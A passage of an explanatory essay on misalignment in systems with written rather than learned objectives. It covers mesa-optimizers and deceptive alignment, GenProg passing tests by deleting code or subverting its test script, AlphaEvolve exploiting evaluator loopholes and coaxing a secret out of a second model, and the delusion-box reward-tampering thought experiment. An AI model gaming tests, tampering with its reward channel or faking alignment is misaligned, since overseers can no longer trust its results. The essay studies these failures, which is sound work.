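# Which AI Misalignment Failures Disappear When No Objective Is Learned

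## What a learned objective is, and what a system without one looks like

AI alignment studies how to make AI systems pursue what their builders and users want. A system is misaligned when it competently pursues something else. This can happen because people specify the wrong goal, or because training produces a system whose actual goal differs from the specified one. The second is possible because, in machine learning, engineers choose a score and run a procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers until the score is high. Nobody writes the resulting program or sets its goal directly.

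Many AI systems are not made that way. A route finder and a factory scheduler both search for good plans, using a definition of "good" that a programmer wrote into the source code. In an engineered system like these, people wrote both the objective and the decision procedure, and anyone with the code can read them. If training never touches the goal, no goal can form unseen during training. It is less obvious how much of the misalignment problem this removes, since a goal that people can read can still be wrong. Answering that requires a fairly exact definition of a learned objective.

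### Base objectives and mesa-objectives

The usual vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Because the definition concerns the system's internal mechanism, behavior alone does not qualify a system as an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search; its designer did the optimizing. Planning algorithms do count, as does gradient descent, the standard training method, which searches through possible settings of a network's weights.

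A base optimizer searches through algorithms and scores them by a rule called the base objective. The algorithm it finds may be a bundle of heuristics with no goal, or it may be another optimizer, a network that runs its own search. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" being their opposite of "meta") and call the criterion of its search the mesa-objective. Programmers specify only the base objective, and the mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to produce good scores in training.

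Outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers intend, and inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective.

In their maze example, engineers reward an agent for reaching a door, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn identical reward throughout training. In mazes with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, an agent that learned the second goal will navigate expertly to the red objects. If the engineers wanted the agent to reach doors, the reward was correct and outer alignment held, so the failure is purely one of inner alignment.

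A little notation shows why training lets this through. Write U for the base objective, L for the mesa-objective, θ for the network's weights and π for a policy, meaning a rule that maps situations to actions. If the mesa-optimizer plans optimally, training amounts to this:

chosen θ = argmax over θ of E[U(π(θ))], where π(θ) = argmax over π of E[L(π | θ)]

Training grades the policy with U and never grades L directly, so any L that yields the same policy on the training data does equally well. On AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, Hubinger gave this as the reason for defining optimizers by their internals, because two models can behave identically throughout training and still generalize in opposite ways, and no one can tell which is which from their training behavior.

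Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*, keeps "inner alignment" for mesa-optimizers and introduces "objective robustness" for the broader case, in which a trained system's apparent goal differs from the base objective whether or not the system runs a search. The broader case matters because a network could head for red objects out of something like habit, without searching. The 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues argued from theory. They expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time, and described their work as speculative.

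Some researchers reject the whole decomposition into inner and outer alignment. Alex Turner criticized a common strategy built on it, which is to capture what people want in a loss function, train on that function, and get the AI to care about nothing else. According to *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, he finds either an unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption in each step. In an engineered system, the last step needs no extra work because the search has no other criterion to use, so the difficulty shifts to writing the objective well enough.

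In *Inner Alignment*, a popular explainer of the 2019 paper, Harth concedes that the scheme fits black-box search over a large space of models. That covers most machine learning as of 2020, but not what the field did before 2000. Harth adds that when a system contains hand-coded parts, inner alignment may apply to some components and not to others. It therefore makes sense to examine an engineered system part by part.

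### The parts of an engineered optimizer

For example, a delivery company's planning software might have a written objective, again called U, which is the number of parcels marked as delivered by the end of the day. Its world model, M, uses a road map, travel times and shop opening hours to predict the outcome M(a) of a plan a. Its search proposes plans and keeps the one with the highest U(M(a)). Because the search applies U to a predicted outcome, its choice reflects the real world only as far as M is accurate.

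A simple planner needs nothing more. A system that improves with use also needs credit assignment, a rule for deciding which of its parts to reward for a success. This lets the planner, for example, try its more productive route-swapping tricks first. Ordinary software can't change its own code, but some systems can change parts of theirs, in the extreme case including the search procedure, the credit rule and the objective.

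Eurisko had all of these parts, which makes it the most useful historical case. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived the program in 1976 as a successor to AM, his earlier program for exploring elementary mathematics. *EURISKO* (1983) describes how the program looked for new concepts and new rules of thumb, or heuristics, in fields from set theory to chip design. It stored everything as units, records with named slots. Each heuristic was also a unit, and its conditions and actions were spread over many slots that each held a few lines of Lisp code. Lenat had found that mutating big blocks of code almost always produced junk, while mutating small slots often produced another meaningful rule. Since heuristics were units like any other, heuristics could inspect, modify and create heuristics.

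Each unit has a Worth score between 0 and 1000, so a person can read the program's credit assignment on the screen. In the version that designed fleets for the science-fiction wargame Traveller, the unit for the energy gun started at 500 on two scales, Worth and MyWorth. Worth represented how useful energy guns are on a ship, and it fell to 100 after many simulated battles showed that enough armor made a ship immune to them. MyWorth represented how useful the unit had been to the program's own explorations, and it fell only to 400, after an attempt to draw analogies with other weapons led nowhere.

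Eurisko keeps an agenda for each topic, such as games or number theory. The agenda lists tasks, each with reasons for doing it and a priority rating. The program runs three nested loops. The outer loop picks a topic, the middle loop picks a task from that topic's agenda, and the inner loop picks a heuristic that bears on the task. Before running the top task, Eurisko re-evaluates the task's reasons and returns it to the agenda if its rating drops below the runner-up's. In a post-mortem afterwards, it records the time spent and the rules that succeeded, and determines whether the task deserves another attempt.

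In the wargame, U was victory in simulated battles. M was a simulator based on the published rules, for which Lenat added 146 units by hand. The search used heuristics to mutate fleets and Worth scores to assign credit. Eurisko could modify nearly all of its code, including the control loop, but Lenat reports that its changes to its own control code always ended in bugs, and he eventually had to protect a small core from modification. Eurisko's fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982.

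Eurisko was not perfectly legible, for two reasons. First, Lenat reviewed the results about every twelve hours of machine time, deleting heuristics he considered invalid and rewarding those he understood and liked. He split the credit for the win roughly 60/40 in his own favor. His taste therefore helped determine which rules survived, but it appears nowhere in the code. Second, hardly anyone could read the code for decades. White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO (+Traveller?) found in public archives* that Lenat guarded the source closely and later said he had kept no copy. It resurfaced in 2023, and anyone can now use seveno4's *EURISKO* repository to run it under a revived Lisp environment.

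### What a plan promises and what it delivers

With the parts on the table, it is possible to say where a bad result came from. The bookkeeping for this is a convenience, not a finding from the literature, and the algebra is trivial. Let T(a) be the outcome that plan a really produces, and let V be the value that people place on an outcome, measured on the same scale as U. The planner promises U(M(a)). People receive V(T(a)). The overestimate splits in two:

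U(M(a)) − V(T(a)) = (U(M(a)) − U(T(a))) + (U(T(a)) − V(T(a)))

The first bracket is the model error, which compares the predicted and real outcomes under the same written objective. The second is the specification error, which compares the real outcome's score under the written objective with its true value.

Suppose the delivery planner predicts that drivers will mark 10 parcels as delivered. The map lacks some roadworks, so they mark only 7. They scanned 4 of those at the depot gate to meet the target, and the other 3 reached a customer. The overestimate is 10 − 3 = 7, of which 10 − 7 = 3 is model error and 7 − 3 = 4 is specification error. If the company corrects the map and the planner still chooses the same plan, the forecast drops to 7, which matches the number marked as delivered, but customers still get 3 parcels.

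Either term can be negative, so a forecast may match reality only because two errors cancel. Nobody has a formula for V (if the company had one, it would use it as U), so in practice people estimate V afterwards, for example by phoning customers. Settling for a mediocre plan when a better one existed wastes an opportunity but doesn't make the forecast wrong, so a poor search doesn't show up in either term. Search still matters, because the planner picks the plan with the highest predicted score, and errors in a plan's favor make it more likely to be picked.

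The specification error is the outer alignment problem in numerical form. The model error has no counterpart in the inner/outer scheme because it is a mistake about the world and leaves the goal unchanged.

A trained policy adds a third gap, because it may not be maximizing U at all. If it runs its own search, it maximizes L, and M now stands for whatever world model formed inside the network. Adding and subtracting once more gives:

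L(M(a)) − V(T(a)) = (L(M(a)) − L(T(a))) + (L(T(a)) − U(T(a))) + (U(T(a)) − V(T(a)))

The middle bracket is the inner alignment gap. When the maze agent reaches a red object that is not a door, L gives 1 and U gives 0, so the gap is 1. In the delivery planner, L and U are the same function, so the bracket is guaranteed to be zero for every plan, including plans in situations that no programmer tested. The guarantee covers only this bracket. A trained policy that runs no search has no L to put into the formula, but one can still observe when its actions score badly on U.

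### Four grades of system

Real systems differ in how much of them people wrote. Four grades cover most of the range.

| Grade | Who supplies the objective | What people did not write | Gaps that can open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hand-written planner | Programmers | Nothing | Model, specification |
| Search over readable rules or programs | Programmers, unless the system can rewrite it | The rules or programs it finds | Model, specification; the inner gap if a program it finds runs its own search |
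| Written objective with a learned world model | Programmers | The world model | Model, specification; the inner gap if the learned model runs its own search |
| Trained policy | Programmers supply a base objective; training may produce another | The whole decision procedure | All three |

The fixed planner seems to be a clear case of a system without a learned objective, though one could object that programmers also try out versions and keep what tests well, which would make the programmer a base optimizer. But a programmer normally writes the criterion directly, whereas gradient descent, as Hubinger and colleagues describe it, selects a mesa-optimizer only by its output. The distinction can blur, since someone who adjusts forty coefficients in a chess program's scoring formula until it wins more games is doing a small amount of training by hand.

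Searching over readable programs, as Eurisko did, does not by itself rule out a learned objective. Hubinger and colleagues consider a hypothetical base optimizer that looks for the shortest program that solves a task, and they think it fairly plausible that this program would be an optimizer. A lookup table that learns a separate output for each input can never be an optimizer. Eurisko's rules had only a few lines per slot, so they were probably too small for a learned objective to be much of a worry, but that reasoning would not apply to a modern search over long programs.

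A system can resemble one with a written objective and a learned world model but still have a learned objective. In one design that Hubinger and colleagues discuss, a network learns to predict the base objective, and a readable, hard-coded search maximizes the prediction. Training can then target the base objective directly, which they consider an improvement, but the training data still don't fully determine the network's predictions in other situations.

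Trained policies include the large language models behind today's chatbots. They are also where deceptive alignment could arise. A deceptively aligned mesa-optimizer behaves well in training so that training will not change its own goal.

A system has no learned objective if, wherever it compares candidates and keeps the better one, it uses a criterion that people wrote and that no process that selects by performance has since altered. The delivery planner passes this test. A planner with a learned map passes if the network that supplies the map runs no search of its own. A trained policy might also pass, since it may contain no search, but nobody can establish that by reading the training code.

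Learned estimates of a written standard are the borderline case. Eurisko's Worth scores came partly from its own runs and guided its choice of tasks. Similarly, the Go, chess and shogi programs that Hubinger and colleagues cite combine a hard-coded tree search with learned heuristics. It seems reasonable to provisionally count both as systems without a learned objective, because the written standard can still correct the estimate. Eurisko's fleets, for example, won or lost their battles regardless of the Worth scores. A system would no longer qualify if it could rewrite the standard.

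"No learning" is a much stronger condition than "no learned objective". Eurisko, which Lenat subtitled "A Program That Learns New Heuristics and Domain Concepts", did learn in the ordinary sense of the word, and so does a route planner that fits its travel times to GPS records. A ban on learning would exclude both and leave only the fixed planner, while a ban on learned objectives would still allow a system to discover rules and model the world from data. Systems that learn, but don't learn an objective, are the ones capable enough to make the question of which failures disappear interesting.

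## Gaming an objective that people wrote

Specification gaming means scoring well on a stated objective without doing what the people who wrote it wanted. A system can do this without any cunning. GenProg, a tool that repairs software bugs automatically, is a good example because it is so simple. It edits a faulty program, runs the program's tests and keeps the edits that let the program pass more of them. It contains no neural network, and its only goal is the number of tests passed.

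### How GenProg repaired programs by deleting code

GenProg takes a buggy program and a test suite, which is a set of inputs with scripts that check how the program handles each one. At least one test fails because of the bug. GenProg makes many variants of the program by adding, removing and replacing statements, and it scores each variant by the number of tests it passes. It makes the next generation from the better-scoring variants, and the search succeeds when a variant passes every test. The written objective U is therefore the number of tests passed. The true value V depends on whether the bug is gone and the rest of the program still works.

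In 2012 GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in open-source programs such as PHP, gzip and Wireshark. Qi, Long and colleagues checked the published patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). They applied the patches, recompiled the programs and compared their outputs with the correct ones. They call a patch plausible if the patched program gives the right output on every input in the test suite, and correct if the patch removes the defect. Of GenProg's 414 patches, 110 were plausible and 5 were correct. The 5 correct patches fixed 2 of the 105 defects.

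Qi and colleagues had a failing test for every patch they judged incorrect, and the patches they accepted behaved the same way as the developers' own fixes, so harsh grading doesn't explain the result. A better defense of GenProg is that 36 of the 105 supposed defects were deliberate changes in functionality rather than bugs.

Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 were equivalent to deleting one statement or block, or to inserting a single "return" or "exit" so that the code after it never runs.

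A defect in libtiff, a library for TIFF images, shows how this happens. The library had a check against integer overflow, which occurs when a number grows too large for its storage. Attackers can exploit such overflows, but the check also fired when it shouldn't. One test triggered the false alarm, but no test contained an input that the check ought to stop. Suppose the suite has 78 tests and the unpatched library passes 77. A patch that corrects the check and a patch that deletes it would both pass all 78. U scores the two patches equally, so the search returns whichever it reaches first. Deleting a statement takes one edit, while correcting a condition requires the right new code, so the deletion is probably much easier to reach. The generated patches did delete the check, which reopened a security hole that could let a remote attacker run code.

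GenProg scored each patch by running the real patched program, so this failure involves no model error. The search also used exactly the criterion that people gave it, so the inner alignment gap is zero and the whole overestimate is specification error.

The tie between the two patches resembles the one between doors and red objects in the maze. The tie in the maze allowed an unintended goal to form inside a network and steer it later, while GenProg's tie produced only a bad patch, which anyone can read. Reading the patches did not expose the problem quickly, though being able to read them should be an advantage. In an earlier study by other researchers, developers found GenProg's patches at least as easy to maintain as human-written ones. Qi and colleagues point out that this is less surprising if most of the patches just delete code, and they found no indication that any of the developers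 noticed the patches were wrong.

Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, was built to see how much GenProg's search contributed. It forces a condition to be always true or always false, inserts a return, or deletes a statement. It tries these edits in a fixed order on the 500 statements most likely to be related to the bug. The table compares Kali with GenProg and two related tools, RSRepair (which searches at random) and AE.

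| Tool | Defects it reportedly fixed | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch | Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 | All, by design |

Kali did at least as well as the other tools on both measures, partly because GenProg's fitness function gave its search almost no guidance. For most defects only one test fails at the start, so a useless variant and a finished repair differ by a single point, with no intermediate score to mark progress. Genetic search then degenerates into random search. So gaming doesn't require a powerful optimizer, although stronger search makes it worse.

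### Weak tests, and what stronger tests changed

Missing tests explain why plausible patches were wrong, but 304 of GenProg's patches were implausible, meaning they gave wrong outputs on inputs already in the test suite. GenProg accepted them mainly because of what Qi and colleagues call weak proxies, which are tests that check something easier than correct output. Of libtiff's 78 test scripts, 73 checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, the conventional signal for success. A patch that makes the program quit early with that code passes such a test without producing an image. Of the 155 libtiff patches GenProg accepted, 137 were implausible.

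As far as Qi and colleagues could tell, libtiff's own developers wrote those scripts for their own use. That seems reasonable, because a programmer who fixes a bug knows what the library is for and would not consider making it quit early, so a crude test catches most of the mistakes they make. Human developers usually produced correct patches for the same defects, but they worked from the test suite and a great deal of unwritten knowledge about V, while GenProg had only the test suite.

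Qi and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, writing better tests. They repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed each bad patch, and reran GenProg on every combination of defect and random seed that had produced an incorrect patch. GenProg produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of which passed the tests but were incorrect. After the researchers added tests that exposed those patches too, GenProg produced none.

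They offer two explanations. First, GenProg's search space may not contain correct patches for these defects. The search space of a later system, SPR, includes correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and only 3 of those patches are also in GenProg's space. Second, the search algorithm may be too inefficient to find correct patches that do exist, which fits the problem with the fitness function. Both explanations could be true, and the reruns don't settle how much each contributes. In either case, a better objective turned false successes into visible failures, which is valuable even though it doesn't by itself repair programs.

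Additional information about V helped somewhat. Prophet learns from successful human patches which features good patches tend to have. Adding this learned component to the criterion let it generate correct patches for 14 defects on the same benchmark.

Results on a different benchmark suggest that the problem extends beyond one set of badly written scripts. In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs*, Durieux, Martinez and colleagues (2015) reimplemented GenProg and Kali for Java and ran them, along with their own tool Nopol, on 224 bugs that other researchers had collected. Nopol derives constraints that a repaired condition must satisfy and solves them, rather than evolving programs. Together the three tools found 59 patches for 41 bugs. The team examined 42 of the patches by hand and judged 8 correct and 26 incorrect, but lacked the expertise to decide on the other 8. Deletion alone fixed fewer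 bugs than GenProg by the tests' standard, with Kali patching 9 and GenProg 16, but the team's version of Kali had just one of the original's three kinds of edit.

### AlphaEvolve and its loopholes

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, runs a similar loop with much better proposals. It keeps a population of programs. In each round, a large language model receives some of the better-scoring programs, along with advice from the user, and writes modified versions. An evaluator, ordinary code that the user normally supplies, runs and scores each new program. Later rounds build on the high scorers.

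In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested the system on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solutions on most of them and improved on several. The evolved programs were usually search procedures themselves. Each had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best mathematical object it could, and received that object's score. Such a program may count as an optimizer under the definition that Hubinger and colleagues use, so it could have an inner gap. The loopholes the team reports don't depend on an inner gap, because the evaluator itself gave high scores to the wrong things.

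The team calls this a "cheating phenomenon", and their clearest example concerns triangles in graphs. A graph is a set of points with edges joining some of the pairs. Its edge density is the share of pairs that are joined, and its triangle density is the share of triples in which all three points are joined to each other. The mathematician Alexander Razborov had already proved a formula for the lowest possible triangle density at each edge density in large graphs. The team wanted AlphaEvolve to rediscover the whole curve that this formula describes.

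Each program had to return 100 lists of numbers, each encoding a graph. The evaluator calculated the two densities of every graph, plotted them as a point, joined neighboring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath. A smaller area was better. Programs soon produced an area smaller than the one under Razborov's curve, which is impossible for a valid solution.

Two familiar graphs show why the straight lines were a mistake. If the vertices of a large graph are split into two equal groups and every pair that crosses between them is joined, the edge density is 1/2 and there are no triangles. With three equal groups, the edge density is 2/3 and the triangle density is 2/9. A straight line between these results gives a triangle density of 1/9, or about 0.111, at an edge density of 7/12, but Razborov's formula puts the real minimum there at about 0.119. The curve of real minimums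 bulges above the line, so the evaluator was giving credit for graphs that cannot exist. AlphaEvolve's programs placed their points to cut off as much of the bulge as possible.

The repair relied on the fact that the minimum triangle density never falls as the edge density rises, and never rises more than three times as fast. From each point, the new evaluator drew a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right, then measured the area beneath all of the lines. In the example, those lines reach heights of 2/9 and 1/4 at an edge density of 7/12, so the evaluator uses the lower height, 2/9, or about 0.222. This is well above the true value of 0.119, but an overestimate can only hurt the program's score, and more points bring the estimate down toward the true value. With this evaluator, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve.

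To make the task harder, the team had told the language model only to find 100 lists of real numbers, without naming the problem, so the model had no stated purpose to disregard. The model proposed sensible changes to working code, and the evaluator's scores determined which were kept. These two roles are even easier to tell apart in a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the result followed the score rather than the instruction. The prompt asked for a construction that works on an n × n grid for every n, but the evaluator tested only values of n that are perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found optimal solutions for all the perfect squares, but a program from one such experiment performed inconsistently on other grid sizes.

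The language model may still matter. GenProg shows that specification gaming can happen without one, but a model that writes competent code probably finds loopholes that random edits would miss. The model is also a trained policy, so it could add its own learned objective to the loop.

Other loopholes in the same project had different causes. In an early experiment, AlphaEvolve could propose any mathematical function, and the evaluator estimated integrals numerically. The runs always ended with a highly irregular function that got an impossibly high score because the estimate was wrong. It makes more sense to count this as specification error, since the evaluator's code was the written objective and the search satisfied that code exactly. One could also call it model error because the estimate stands in for the true integral.

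In another experiment, AlphaEvolve's programs had to identify a hidden function and could pay to question a second, cheaper language model that knew the answer. The cheaper model had instructions not to reveal the function, but certain phrasings led it to do so anyway, and the best programs ended up optimizing how fast they could extract it. The team then restricted the cheaper model to answering "yes" or "no", which seemed to work better, although many of its answers were wrong.

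Users find some of these holes by running the system and checking its output. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, ran about ten shorter AlphaEvolve experiments on each of three problems, partly to close loopholes between runs. In one problem, which involved reconstructing a graph from partial copies of it, the early evaluator compared graphs by a quick fingerprint that two different graphs can occasionally share. Bérczi saw a risk that the programs would learn to match fingerprints instead of graphs, and switched to exact comparison for at least the smaller graphs.

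Bérczi also notes that an evaluator that rewards only complete success gives the search little guidance, a problem that GenProg's flat fitness function illustrates. Partial credit, for example for the right number of edges, gives the search direction, but each such term is another proxy that a program could satisfy without solving the whole problem. Bérczi kept those terms small enough that any gain on the main measure outweighed them.

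### Specifications that come with a proof

Tests and numerical scores cover only some cases, but a formal specification can be checked against every possible run of a model of the system. In model checking, engineers write a requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, and a tool determines whether the model satisfies it in every run, so a bad design can't pass because of an untested input.

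A requirement can still hold for the wrong reason. *LASA* (2025), a paper on verifying chip security, gives the example "every request is eventually followed by a grant". A system that never receives a request satisfies this requirement. Engineers call such a pass vacuous. Beer and colleagues define a formula as passing vacuously if some part of it could be replaced with any other formula without changing the result. If no request ever arrives, "every request is eventually followed by a crash" also passes, so the result doesn't depend on the word "grant".

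*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes Beer and colleagues' observation that about 20% of specifications typically pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They added that such passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumed environment.

Commercial model checkers now detect vacuity automatically as a standard feature, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on the software that runs AI agents. The paper finds no equivalent for the commands and test suites used to decide whether an agent's work is acceptable, and it recommends borrowing the idea. A crude version for libtiff would replace the library's tools with programs that do nothing and return exit code 0, then check which test scripts still pass. The 73 scripts that check only the exit code would still pass.

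A vacuous pass in model checking is usually an accident, because people designed the system and the tool merely checks it. In reactive synthesis, a tool constructs the controller from the specification, so a search is looking for any way to satisfy the formula. The specification commonly has the form "if the assumptions about the environment hold, then the guarantees hold". For example:

A: requests keep arriving forever.

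G: every request eventually gets a grant.

Suppose the assumptions also include a rule that a client may not send a new request while an old one is waiting. A controller that grants each request makes both A and G true. If the controller never grants anything, the client can send at most one request, so A is false. An "if A, then G" statement is true whenever A is false, so this useless controller also provably meets the specification.

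For GR(1), a widely used class of specifications, *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) reports that synthesis tools such as slugs regularly produce controllers that violate the assumptions about the environment and so satisfy the specification as written but not as intended. The guarantee also lapses when the environment breaks an assumption on its own, and *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) notes that the controller may then behave arbitrarily.

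Researchers have proposed several repairs. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) discusses one that requires the controller to keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. This is stricter, but a controller can still force a violation by withholding grants. A stronger requirement is that the controller never prevent the environment from fulfilling its assumptions. This always holds if the environment can fulfill them whatever the controller does, but in the example it can't, because new requests depend on earlier grants. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* instead looks for strategies that achieve both A and G, provided that the environment satisfies A whenever the controller allows it to. This excludes the controller that never grants anything.

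So formal methods remove the part of the specification error that comes from testing only a sample of cases, but not the part that comes from writing down the wrong requirement. Researchers recognized the never-granting controller as a failure because they knew the formula's purpose, which the formula did not express.

### Tampering with the measuring channel

All of these objectives reach the system through some channel, such as an exit code, a sensor reading or a delivery record. The channel gives a reading o(w) when the world is in state w. If programmers define the score U on this reading, the system maximizes U(o(w)). It can raise the score by improving w in the way that people wanted, or by changing how o responds, as the delivery drivers did when they scanned parcels at the depot gate.

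GenProg's PHP patches did something similar. The defects were in the PHP interpreter, the program that runs code written in the PHP programming language. The script that ran the tests was also written in PHP, and GenProg executed it on the patched interpreter, so a patch could alter the behavior of its own tester. If a patch made the script report success despite a failed test, GenProg accepted it. A patch could also pass by crashing the script, because GenProg ignored the low eight bits of the script's exit status, and the remaining bits could be zero, which signals success, even after a crash. GenProg had reported patches for 28 PHP defects, and Qi and colleagues found a plausible patch for only 5 of them. GenProg could produce the faulty patches without representing the tester or planning an attack on it, because some edits affected the tester's report and GenProg kept whatever scored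 well.

In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described an extreme case of this in a thought experiment about a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. If the agent's reward arrives as part of those observations, it can set the reward to the maximum and leave the rest of the world as it is. They argued that a sufficiently capable reward-maximizing agent would use the box. This does not require a goal that formed or changed during training, because using the box earns the highest score on the objective that the programmers wrote. The programmers' mistake is defining that objective on the agent's inputs instead of on the world. An agent that can rewrite its own code can also alter its tests directly.

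The natural repair is for the planner to apply U to the predicted state of the world instead of the predicted reading. A delivery planner that counts parcels in customers' hands gains nothing from scanning a parcel early, as long as its world model represents the parcel and the scan separately. If the company builds that model from the scanning records alone, the model will represent every scanned parcel as delivered, and scanning early will raise the planner's score again.

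## How search magnifies small errors

When a planner scores many plans and keeps the best one, that plan will on average turn out worse than its score. This happens even if the scores are right on average, because a plan whose score is too high is more likely to be chosen than one whose score is too low. Ordinary noise in the scores is enough to cause this, even without a blunder like GenProg's crude tests, and the effect grows with the number of plans.

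### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a delivery planner compares n plans. Plan i has a true value vᵢ and a score sᵢ, which is the planner's prediction of that value. The scores are unbiased, so if the company picked a plan at random, its value would on average equal its score. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that if the company picks the plan with the highest score, it should expect a value lower than that score.

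The proof, as Ben-Haim (2019) sets it out in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, takes one line. Let w be the plan with the highest score and b the plan that is truly best. Then:

s_w − v_w ≥ s_w − v_b ≥ s_b − v_b

The left inequality holds because no plan has a higher true value than b, and the right one because no plan has a higher score than w. The noise doesn't affect which plan is b, so the last term averages zero. The overestimate of the winner, s_w − v_w, therefore averages zero or more. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the noise, or on whether the error comes from the world model or the written objective.

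If all n plans are equally good and each score carries independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the overestimate is the largest of n noise draws. For two plans, the larger draw equals half the sum of the draws plus half the absolute difference between them. The sum averages zero. The difference has a standard deviation of √2, so its absolute value averages √2 × √(2/π), or about 1.13. The average overestimate is half of that, about 0.56.

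Large n has no such simple formula, but numerical methods give 1.54 for 10 plans, and the polynomial fit in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 2.51 for 100. If a planner's forecasts are typically off by 10 parcels, the highest forecast among 100 equally good plans will be about 25 parcels too high. The expected maximum grows slowly after that, since it never exceeds √(2 ln n), which is about 5.3 for a million plans.

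The expected overestimate is largest when the plans are equally good. It is 0.85 for three equal plans, but 0.54 if their true values are −1, 0 and 1. (Smith and Winkler originally reported 0.22, which their 2007 correction attributes to an error in their simulation.) With true values of −3, 0 and 3 it falls to 0.07, because the best plan is chosen 98% of the time and its score is unbiased. The expected overestimate is also smaller when the plans share errors. If a bad weather forecast raises every plan's score by the same amount, it can't affect which plan is chosen.

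The curse affects the forecast and doesn't imply that the choice was bad. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, makes this point. If all the scores are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the plans, the plan with the highest score is still the best bet, but the company should budget for fewer parcels than forecast.

### What a correction needs to know

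Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as evidence about a plan's value and combine it with what one knew beforehand, using Bayes' rule. In the simplest case, the true values of plans are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation τ, and a score adds noise with standard deviation σ. The corrected estimate for a plan with score s is:

m + (τ² / (τ² + σ²)) × (s − m)

The correction pulls each score toward the average, and pulls harder on noisier scores. Suppose plans deliver 100 parcels on average, with τ = 10. A rough simulation gives plan A a score of 130 with σ = 20, and a careful one gives plan B a score of 115 with σ = 5. The correction keeps a fifth of plan A's 30-parcel lead over the average, for a score of 106, and four fifths of plan B's 15-parcel lead, for a score of 112, so the planner should now choose B. If σ were the same for both plans, the correction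 would lower the forecasts without changing their order.

The formula needs m, τ and a value of σ for each plan, and a more realistic version would also need the correlations between errors. Several commenters on lukeprog's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum essay that popularized the remedy, asked where these numbers would come from. One of them objected that identical options are a corner case, and that the essay doesn't show that Bayesian analysis helps much with a typical decision. This seems a fair criticism of the essay. A company with ten years of delivery records can estimate these quantities for ordinary routes, but not for a plan unlike anything it has tried, and a wide search will find many such plans.

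### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Random noise is one of four ways a score can diverge from a goal, according to Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). They call it a Goodhart effect when optimization destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. The examples below all involve systems with written objectives.

| Variant | Why the proxy and the goal separate | Example |
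|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise | A route finder prefers a road because its three recorded trips happened to hit green lights |
| Extremal | The relationship holds for ordinary cases and fails at extreme values | A numerical estimate of an integral works for ordinary functions, but AlphaEvolve's search ended at highly irregular ones where it failed |
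| Causal | Acting on the proxy breaks its connection with the goal | Short stops go with successful deliveries because the customer is at home; a scheduler that caps all stops makes drivers leave before anyone answers the door |
| Adversarial | Another party with different goals responds to the proxy | A search engine ranks pages by the number of links to them, so site owners buy links |

The optimizer's curse is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls it probably the easiest variant to beat, since Bayes' rule corrects for it. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. Both can be right, because a good correction removes the forecast's bias but can't recover information missing from the noisy score.

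The extremal variant is more worrying. A planner can sample thousands of ordinary plans, find that score and value agree closely, and still choose a plan from a region where they don't. Its tests don't reveal this disagreement because they cover only ordinary plans.

How much harm follows depends on how often very large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where optimizing the measure further is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. They prove that which one applies depends on the tail of the distribution of differences between the measure and the goal, and that a long tail makes harm more likely. When the tail is long, enormous errors are rare but still common enough that a search through enough plans will find one.

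None of the four variants requires a learned objective. The adversarial variant requires a second party, so it does not occur in a planner that works alone, such as one that packs boxes into a truck.

### When looking further ahead makes a chess program worse

For decades, chess programs have combined heavy search with a crude written objective. A classical program looks a fixed number of moves ahead and scores the resulting positions with a hand-written formula, which mostly counts pieces. It then works backward to the current position, assuming that each side picks its best move. This procedure is called minimax search.

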